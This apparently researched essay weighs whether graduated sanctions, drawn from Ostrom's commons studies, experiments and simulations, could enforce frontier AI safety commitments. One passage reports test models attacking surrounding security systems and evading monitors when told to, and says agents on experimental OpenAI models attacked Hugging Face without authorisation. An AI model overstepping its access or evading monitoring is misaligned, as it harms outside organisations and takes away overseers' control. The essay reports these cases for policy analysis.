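# Graduated sanctions for breaches of frontier AI safety commitments

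## The safety commitments, and what counts as a breach or a sanction

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of a breach. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom counted them among the features of communities that manage shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, without ruining them. Graduated sanctions could also apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or stopping work. Most began as voluntary, and some now have the force of law.

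The commitments mostly concern disasters and cover everyday faults, such as biased answers, only in passing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found three dangers recurring most often: a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a model automates cyberattacks, or a model automates AI research itself. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that automated research could bring new capabilities and risks, including loss of control of the system, faster than the company's oversight can catch them.

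How severe a harm must be to count varies considerably. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. California's AI safety law, SB 53, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so an accident that killed two hundred people would meet the law's threshold but neither company's. For the dangers it tracks most closely, OpenAI also requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". This condition is close to irrecoverable harm, which is damage so large or lasting that no later penalty, repair or compensation can make up for it.

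### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies made commitments that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

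The White House's July 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight promises. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, and publish a report on every significant new model. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. The promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

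Some of these promises are easy to check, such as the promise to publish reports on new models. Others are almost impossible to breach, because a company that promises to "work toward" sharing information, or to "prioritize" research on societal risks, can almost always point to something it has done. The text does not require anyone to stop developing a model, and it contains no penalties. The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

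The promise to stop came ten months later, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to a new set of commitments. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The UK government has since added names to the official list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR counted four later signatories by December 2025.

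AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could keep risks below the thresholds, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish the details before the next summit, in France. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

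The Seoul text contains no penalty for breaking these commitments, no complaints procedure and no judge of compliance. It relies instead on internal accountability and public reporting. Companies agree to assign roles and resources for keeping the commitments, and to report publicly on how they carry them out, except where a report would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence, so a company that reported no outside involvement would still meet this commitment. In the definitions, the signatories accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is probably the most useful line for an outside critic.

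Voluntary promises were already in doubt. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough and when mandatory ones would come, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

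### How a safety framework works

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, in which each developer says which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In most frameworks, the developer sets a capability threshold, tests new models against it, specifies the safeguards required at that threshold, and then uses the test results to decide whether to continue training or release the model.

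OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

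This happened with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, during which Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

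The safeguards had to cover two dangers, malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that can halt a suspicious task, limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, and released Astra on 3 September. The release announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

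OpenAI must therefore judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may contribute when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

The same holds for the duty to stop. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one stage of training its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. Whether this was the promised halt depends on when the new standard counts as specified, and the framework gives no outsider the authority to decide that.

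Of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for changing the policy.

### Missed, weakened and unlawful

A missed commitment is a promise still in force that the developer carried out late or not at all. Anthropic (2026) reports a small example on its policy page. In 2024, it finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline.

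A weakened commitment is a promise that the developer rewrote or withdrew, so that later conduct no longer breaks it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has included industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

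Breaking some promises can also be illegal. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publishing.

A developer that misses a commitment can respond by weakening it. After its three-day delay, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. That argument is reasonable, and the delay probably did no harm. But an evaluation five months after the last one would comply with the new policy even though it would have breached the old one.

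Companies that weaken their commitments are hard to punish because they can no longer break the rules they removed. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they publish their reasons, and SB 53 is similar. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, on how little the law requires: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

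Retreats are also hard to tell from honest corrections. Anthropic said it rewrote its commitments in 2026 because, if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This reasoning suits its commercial interest but isn't frivolous, and the company retained a promise to delay where it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI had allowed for a similar situation in its framework a year earlier. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A company that used this clause would lower its protection without breaking or rewriting its commitments. A rule that punished every softened promise would give developers good reason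 to write vague ones from the start.

Reinterpreting a commitment can have the same effect as rewriting it. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated High for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI denied any violation. It said that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The framework includes that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so the critics have a fair point about the text.

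### What counts as a sanction

A sanction here means a penalty that someone outside a company imposes on it because of a breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an employee's report of noncompliance proves true. Neither company sets out a scale of corrective actions, although the phrase suggests one, and action that a company takes to correct itself does not count as a sanction.

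Sanctions differ in who imposes them, what they take away and how fast they act. The speeds below are rough expectations.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it takes away | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational cost | Watchdogs, journalists, customers, staff | Trust, and perhaps sales and recruits | Days |
| Exclusion from an industry body | Fellow members | Membership, shared information, a say in standards | Weeks or months, once members agree |
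| Loss of government access | Government agencies | Contracts and cooperation with officials | Days, if an agency chooses; often longer |
| Investor pressure | Shareholders and lenders | Cheap capital, or managers' freedom to decide | Days for a share price, months for a vote |
| Legal penalties | Regulators, prosecutors, courts | Money, or the freedom to continue an activity | Months or years, barring an emergency order |

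Sanctions differ greatly in speed. The Midas Project made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex within about a week of the model's release, but the complaint by itself did only some damage to OpenAI's reputation. Legal action took longer after the 2026 agent incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models under test gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In July, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state announced its lawsuit four months later, in November, in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit seeks money, a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct and the removal of a public danger, so the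 consequences for OpenAI could be substantial.

A delay of that length may be tolerable after a precursor breach, such as a skipped test, which does little harm itself but raises the chance of irrecoverable harm. People survive a breach of this kind, and the developer can still be corrected. Can penalties that start low and rise with seriousness and repetition keep frontier developers to their safety commitments when the first serious breach might cause irrecoverable harm? If these penalties work only on precursor breaches, what has to guard against other breaches?

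## Graduated penalties in villages, laboratories and simulations

Most of the evidence that penalties can start low and still work comes from farmers and herders. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied common-pool resources such as pastures, forests and irrigation water, which many people share and where what one person takes is unavailable to the others. She found communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed such resources themselves for more than a century, and in one case for more than a thousand years, although many scholars had presumed that users could not organise themselves to do so.

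Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from communities that manage shared resources. The fifth is graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users of the resource, or officials who answer to the users, impose them.

Field studies of this kind show what long-lived communities did, but they can't show how a village would have fared under harsher fines. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the penalty and hold everything else constant, although the players have far less at stake than a farmer in a drought. Mathematical models can simulate thousands of decisions across a population, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions.

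### What villagers paid for breaking the rules

Some of the oldest figures come from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district organised much like neighbouring Valencia. Its books of fines survive for 1443, when officials imposed 441 fines, and 1486, when they imposed 499. Ostrom relies on the historian Thomas Glick's study of these books. About 42% of the fines were for taking water illegally, and the rest were for harming others, for instance by flooding a road or wasting water. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases, and farmers brought the others.

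The rules allowed high fines, but farmers paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. Stolen water could save a whole season's crop in a dry year, so the fine was usually a small fraction of what a thief stood to gain.

Most farmers obeyed anyway. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. If the guards missed three out of every four thefts, the true rate would still be only about 3%. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appeared in the book again. One small fine may have been enough for most of them, or they may have learned to avoid the guards.

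Castellón shows that low fines can coexist with high compliance, but it is weaker evidence that penalties rose for repeat offences, because Glick's list of the factors that affected fines does not include the offender's record. The evidence is clearer for the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, where the political scientist Margaret McKean found written codes that set escalating penalties according to the offender's past behaviour. In most villages, hired "detectives" patrolled the closed commons on horseback and could settle the matter with an occasional offender by demanding cash and sake. Offenders also lost what they had cut and had to pay the village a fine to recover their confiscated tools and horses. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence and how readily the offender made amends. Villages occasionally used the most serious penalties,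 ostracism and banishment.

The villages also adjusted penalties to the reason for a breach. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the closed commons. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village had them make a donation to the school.

Some communities started with high penalties. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel forbade its citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed in winter, and set substantial fines for breaking this rule. An official collected the fines and kept half. Cheating was hard because the herdsmen had to count every family's cows to work out its share of the summer's cheese. Easy detection may have mattered more than the size of the fine.

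### Why a low first penalty can be enough

Ostrom explains the low fines with the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, which the political scientist Margaret Levi developed to describe taxpayers. Most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, but only while they believe that others are paying too, and that belief depends on the government's power to punish those who don't. On this view, a penalty both discourages the offender and assures everyone else that they are not fools for obeying.

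Catching an offender stops the breach and may return what he took. It also shows him that others in his position are likely to be caught, so he has less reason to think that everyone cheats. He then pays a small fine and loses some of his reputation for reliability, which can hurt more than the fine in a village where everyone hears about it.

Some people who break a rule would normally comply but have made a mistake or are facing an unusual emergency. A large fine can leave them resentful and less willing to follow the rules afterwards. The guard may also want some understanding if he is ever in the same position. But repeated breaches suggest that the offender doesn't accept the rules and that others may follow his example, so Ostrom expects the guards to raise the penalty.

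This reasoning fits a lapse such as Anthropic's round of evaluations that finished three days late. A mild public penalty would have shown that somebody was checking, and a heavy one might have taught the company to promise less. But the reasoning depends on what the enforcers know, and Ostrom recommends graduated punishment for settings where they know a great deal about the offender's circumstances. A village guard could usually tell a desperate neighbour from a habitual thief, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a missed safety test was an honest mistake or a calculated one.

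Two Japanese cases show that leniency depended on how much harm a breach could do. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one village broke the forest rules by cutting oversized trees or sneaking into the commons at night. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised with the offenders and were confident that the problem was temporary and could not really hurt the commons. In the village of Shiwa, a severe drought made it very tempting to break the dikes and steal water, and a single theft could have done great harm to other farmers. Ostrom treats this as a situation in which 100% compliance was essential. Shiwa relied on prevention more than on graduated penalties. All the adult men, including the regular guards, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. They watched one another because even the guards might have given in to temptation.

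### How well the principle has held up

Ostrom chose communities that had lasted, so her main cases cannot show how often communities with graduated sanctions fail. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the evidence allowed. Only 36 cases contained enough information to judge both the outcome and the presence of graduated sanctions. The table compares the graduated sanctions principle with two principles about monitoring.

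| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Monitors who check users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 25% for those without, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Cox and colleagues call this principle "moderately well supported". Success was about twice as strongly linked to accountable monitors as to graduated sanctions. If these figures carry over to AI at all, deciding who inspects the developers and whom the inspectors answer to should come before designing the scale of penalties.

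The figures do not prove that graduated sanctions caused the successes. Communities that graduate their penalties may also be better at monitoring or settling disputes, and 36 cases are too few to separate these effects. Outcomes can also influence which measures a community adopts. One study in the review found that, among 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble.

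Graduated sanctions seem to do little if they are written down but not enforced. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some critics doubt that close communities need sanctions at all. The researcher Frances Cleaver found that people sharing water in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus, and that the village that cooperated best over water also had the liveliest social life.

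The strongest counter-evidence comes from European archives. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) coded the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England over several centuries. Only 42% of the Dutch regulatory decisions and 45% of the Spanish ones involved a sanction, compared with 79% in England, where manor courts had more control and ordinary users less. Graduated sanctions were rarer still, at 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and none in England. Spanish commons more often varied the penalty with the circumstances or the offender's status.

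The Dutch examples show how written rules graduated penalties. In 1806, the common of Raalterwoold fined people 2 guilders for a first offence of collecting manure, 6 for a second, and 12 for the third and every later offence. In 1617, Coevorden charged the owner of an unbranded animal one daalder, and another daalder if he still had not branded it within eight days. After a third warning, Coevorden confiscated the animal, so an owner could lose it within weeks.

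De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom suggested. Their evidence is good on what communities wrote down, but it leaves out informal penalties, which the archives do not record. This gap matters because written rules can differ from practice. In Castellón, the rules set high fines, but farmers actually paid pennies. We don't know whether guards in the Dutch and English commons were similarly lenient towards first offenders. It's reasonable to conclude that lasting communities often treated first offenders gently, and that a formal schedule of rising penalties was probably not a common way to do this.

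In the archival study, Dutch commoners were more likely to attach a sanction to a rule when it protected subsoil resources, the only resources in the data that did not renew themselves. The English records show no such pattern. The Dutch users seem to have relied less on goodwill where an offender could do irrecoverable harm.

### What happens in the laboratory

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports an experiment using a game in which players shared a resource and could punish those who took too much. It compared strict sanctions with graduated ones, which depended on how often and how far a player had broken the rules before. It also compared groups that chose their type of sanction with groups that had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long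 term. The study found only partial evidence that people cooperate more under sanctions they have chosen.

The words "in the long term" matter for AI because a ladder of penalties takes time to work. Players have to break rules, receive small penalties and adjust before the higher steps have any effect. That delay is not a drawback when early breaches only shrink the shared pool, but it would be a serious one if an early breach could end the game.

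Letting a group choose its own sanctions can also fail when its members are not inclined to cooperate. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling sorted participants by how inclined they were to cooperate. Uncooperative groups reached high levels of cooperation when the experimenters imposed monitoring and sanctions, but not when the groups had to vote for them. Frontier developers are closer to the voting groups, since the Seoul signatories wrote commitments without penalties and let each company decide how far outsiders would check it. It is hard to tell whether the companies are inclined to cooperate, but if they are not, this evidence suggests they would be unlikely to vote for the sanctions they need.

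Other experiments imitate climate negotiations, and *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises their results. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. If the group spends too little, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers heavy losses. Groups usually avoid crossing the threshold when the players know exactly where it is, but when they are unsure, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost certain.

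When players know the threshold, each can see that holding back even a little may ruin everyone, including himself. If they are unsure where it is, holding back a little raises the risk only slightly, so each player is tempted to keep some money and hope the threshold is further away. Uncertain thresholds still produced more cooperation than no threshold.

Frontier developers do not know where the danger begins. OpenAI could not tell at first whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed even the company's own Critical threshold. Safety frameworks try to solve this by drawing a line in advance, which probably helps, since a rival or a regulator can at least ask whether a model has crossed it. But each company draws its own line, and no one knows how close any of these lines is to the point where a disaster becomes likely. Penalties for crossing a written line can therefore encourage caution, but they do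 not create the clear common danger that made the laboratory groups cooperate.

### When models favour patience

Theorists long studied cooperation using a much harsher rule, the grim trigger. Everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and then everyone stops cooperating for good. The threat is so severe that nobody has reason to cheat, provided nobody ever makes a mistake.

Graduated sanctions replace this single threat with a penalty that follows the offender's record. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) writes the sanction at time *t* as

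S(t) = f(D(0) + D(1) + … + D(t − 1)),

where D is 1 for each period in which the member broke the rules and 0 for each period in which it complied. The function f rises with the total, so a third breach costs more than a first.

The main advantage of this rule is that it tolerates errors in monitoring. Suppose an innocent member has a 1% chance of being wrongly accused in each period. Over 100 periods, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Under the grim trigger, cooperation would therefore probably collapse even if nobody cheated. Under a graduated rule, the member would expect to pay about one small fine.

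The formula also has two weaknesses. It counts past breaches permanently, so false accusations pile up and an innocent member will eventually face heavy penalties. A real scheme would need to allow appeals or let old breaches expire, or at least set a ceiling like the one in Raalterwoold. The formula also counts every breach equally, whether it is a late report or the release of a dangerous model. A scheme for AI would have to weight breaches by severity, so that a serious first offence went straight to a high step.

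Mild penalties can also act too slowly. In a model of a population that shares a resource, *Using mathematical modeling to ask meaningful biological questions* (2018) found that moderate punishment gave over-consumers time to multiply. By the time the punishment had an appreciable effect, there were too many of them for it to work. Severe punishment applied moderately did better than moderate punishment applied severely. Something similar could happen among AI companies if a developer that skips tests releases its models sooner, wins customers and grows. A fine that hurt at the first breach might be trivial by the third, and rivals might have copied the behaviour. To avoid this, penalties would have to grow faster than the offender's gains.

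Other simulations vary the strength of punishment without raising it for repeat offenders. In *A double-edged sword* (2015), punishers who differed in severity were better at removing free-riders who leave the punishing to others, but uniform punishment generally reduced crime at least as well. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) tested a rule under which punishers doubled the sanction only when more than half of their neighbours were cooperating. Such strategies cut enforcement costs by about 15% with the same level of compliance. Both results suggest that enforcers can gain by choosing when to be strict, although neither tests whether a first offence deserves a lighter penalty than a second.

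### A race between AI developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two AI companies racing to dominate a market. In every round, each company either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and take time, so a safe company moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one moves at a faster speed, *s*. The first to finish takes a large prize, and the two share it if they tie. An unsafe winner runs a risk, *r*, of a disaster that destroys all of its gains.

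In most of the researchers' simulations, the race takes a safe developer 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000. Precautions cost 1 per round, and the two developers share market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer moves at speed 1.5. These values give the following average payoffs per round.

| A developer's own conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
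| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − r) | 77 × (1 − r) |

Two safe developers split the prize, so each receives 50 per round, plus 2 in market income and minus 1 for precautions. An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, unless a disaster occurs.

If the risk of disaster is 50%, a developer with a safe rival earns 76.2 by being unsafe and 51 by being safe. With an unsafe rival, it earns 38.5 by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe. Being unsafe earns more in both cases, so both developers choose it and earn 38.5 each, although they would have earned 51 each if both had been safe.

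This conflict between private and common interest arises only when the risk *r* is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33% and 78% here. Below that range, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones even after allowing for disasters. Above it, developers tend to settle on safety by themselves, but this upper region shrinks and eventually disappears as more developers join the race.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that has pledged can be punished for unsafe conduct. This gives five strategies.

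| Strategy | Pledges? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | The same, and also punishes a rival that breaks its pledge |
| Pledge-breaker | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

The sanction in the main simulations cuts a pledge-breaker's speed by 1 unit, from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe developer. The rival that imposes the sanction also slows down, by 0.3 units in one version and by a full unit in another, which is all the speed a safe developer has. In a separate version, an outside institution imposes the sanction and the rival loses no speed.

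The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. A player with payoff f(A) adopts the strategy of a player with payoff f(B) with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f(B) − f(A)))), where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The simulation gives the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

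At low risk, open risk-takers dominated. In the lower part of the conflict region, punishers took over and most play was safe. At higher risk, independent safe developers did best. Pledges discouraged unsafe play in the conflict region by making it harder to exploit safe rivals. A developer that broke its pledge lost speed as punishment, and one that refused to pledge faced rivals that also ignored precautions. Some pledge-breakers survived when punishing them badly hurt the punisher too.

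Han and colleagues compared this with a system that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer has made a pledge. When punishment was effective and required little of the punisher, that system also suppressed risk-taking at the low levels of risk where it is beneficial in the model. Voluntary pledges avoided this because developers could openly decline them. The results were similar when an institution imposed the punishment. A smaller sanction of 0.5 units caused less over-regulation in the system without pledges but was less effective in the conflict region.

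In this model, pledges help when developers are free to refuse them, when a breach substantially slows the developer, and when someone can impose that penalty without giving up much. The Seoul commitments met only the first condition, because a watchdog's critical report does not slow a developer's research by a third or more.

The model offers less support for graduated sanctions than for sanctions in general. Its penalty is fixed and does not rise with repetition. Even the smaller penalty tested would cancel the whole advantage of a developer that became 50% faster by ignoring precautions. A first penalty comparable to a fine of a few pennies in Castellón would be far below anything the researchers tested.

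A greater problem is that the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. An unsafe developer loses only its own gains in a disaster, which is why a disaster risk of almost one-third can count as acceptable. If outsiders also lose *k* times what the unsafe developers stood to gain, safety is better for developers and outsiders combined once the risk exceeds (1 − 1/s) / (1 + k). With s at 1.5 and *k* at 10, that threshold falls from 33% to about 3%. The developers' own incentives do not change, so between 3% and 33% the open risk-takers would still dominate, and the freedom to refuse a pledge would protect conduct that society needed to prevent. For irrecoverable harm, *k* could be much larger than 10.

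Han and colleagues let developers refuse to pledge. They call an unsafe developer that never pledged "honest" and leave it unpunished. A company that withdrew its promise before breaking it would join that group and escape punishment in the model, as would a developer that weakened its commitment first.

Han and colleagues describe a different arrangement in races to develop vaccines. A vaccine company earns its prize only after authorities approve its product, so it has to show that it followed the safety procedures. The winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system without such approval. Requiring approval first would remove much of the reward for cutting corners, without anyone having to detect and punish breaches afterwards.

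### Which of these conditions hold among frontier developers

Low first penalties worked where people had many chances to break the rules, others could see what they did, the resource could recover from a breach, and members could not easily leave. Frontier developers only partly meet these conditions.

Developers can breach their commitments repeatedly, because they have to keep testing models, publishing reports and maintaining security. But they do these things much less often than a farmer in Castellón passed an irrigation gate. A company that evaluates its models every six months and misses every deadline reaches its third breach a year after its first. An enforcer that waits for repeated breaches may learn very little about a developer before several new generations of models have arrived, so penalties would have to rise in a few large steps, as they did in Coevorden.

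Some safety commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, and the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published framework with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But testing, security and the use of unreleased models mostly happen inside the company. In the Spanish irrigation districts, the next farmer in line had a strong interest in catching a cheat and watched from beside the canal. Rival AI developers also have a strong interest in catching breaches, but they cannot watch each other's internal work. Outside inspectors with access to the companies would come closer to the accountable monitors that Cox and colleagues found in almost every successful case.

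A frontier developer can easily get out of a voluntary commitment by rewriting it and carrying on with the same business, as Anthropic did with its original promise to pause. By contrast, a villager in Törbel could hardly give up the pasture, and a farmer near Valencia had water rights that came with his land. California's SB 53 makes it harder for developers to get out of their commitments, but a company can still change the framework it has to comply with.

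The cases differ most in whether the damage is recoverable. After a late evaluation or a missing report, there is usually time to correct the developer and to impose a higher penalty for a repeat breach. For these precursor breaches, the experience of the villages is a fair guide. But it includes no community that relied mainly on a low first penalty to protect itself from a breach it could not survive. The closest case is Shiwa, where villagers guarded the dikes every night.

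## Whether rising penalties can deter a breach that cannot be undone

Villagers could be lenient with a first theft because the commons usually recovered from it. Nobody can safely test that leniency on a breach that might cause irrecoverable harm, so the arguments for and against it are mostly theoretical. Ostrom's graduated sanctions punish both serious and repeated breaches more heavily, but economists and legal scholars have separated these two ideas. The case for punishing serious breaches more heavily is strong, but the case for a low first penalty that rises with repetition is weaker than its popularity suggests, and it weakens further as the possible harm grows.

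### When a penalty deters

Most economic work on deterrence starts from an essay that Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than from spending his time and resources on something else. Let *G* be the gain from the offence, *p* the chance of conviction and *F* the penalty. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the offence stops paying when

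p × F > G.

A fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction therefore weighs as much as a certain loss of $100.

The formula seems to imply that convictions should be rare and fines enormous, since inspectors and courts are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, but Becker saw limits to this. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Offenders who enjoy risk also respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that mostly found this pattern. If the people who run frontier developers also enjoy risk, using better inspection to raise the chance of conviction would deter them more than raising the fine by the same percentage.

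In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, George Stigler (1974) added a reason not to threaten the maximum penalty for every offense. He observed that if a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. To deter the larger theft, the expected penalty must rise with the seriousness of the offense, a principle Stigler called marginal deterrence. A regulator that closed a company for filing a report late would have nothing left to threaten if the company then considered releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

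Stigler also noticed that repeat offenders are more likely to be caught. If the chance of conviction for one offence is *p*, the chance of at least one conviction over *n* offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 50%, a developer that commits four small breaches has a 94% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 50% for a developer that commits one large breach. A system that relies on a company's record will therefore be better at catching habitual carelessness than a single reckless decision.

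### A ladder of penalties, worked through

Suppose that each breach of a safety commitment gains a developer $50 million, for instance by getting a model to market sooner. A regulator detects half of all breaches and fines the developer $1 million for the first one it detects, $10 million for the second and $200 million for each one after that. Each breach also carries a 2% chance of irrecoverable harm. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect of the penalties.

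| Breaches detected so far | Next penalty | Expected penalty | Gain | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $0.5 million | $50 million | Breach |
| One | $10 million | $5 million | $50 million | Breach |
| Two | $200 million | $100 million | $50 million | Comply |

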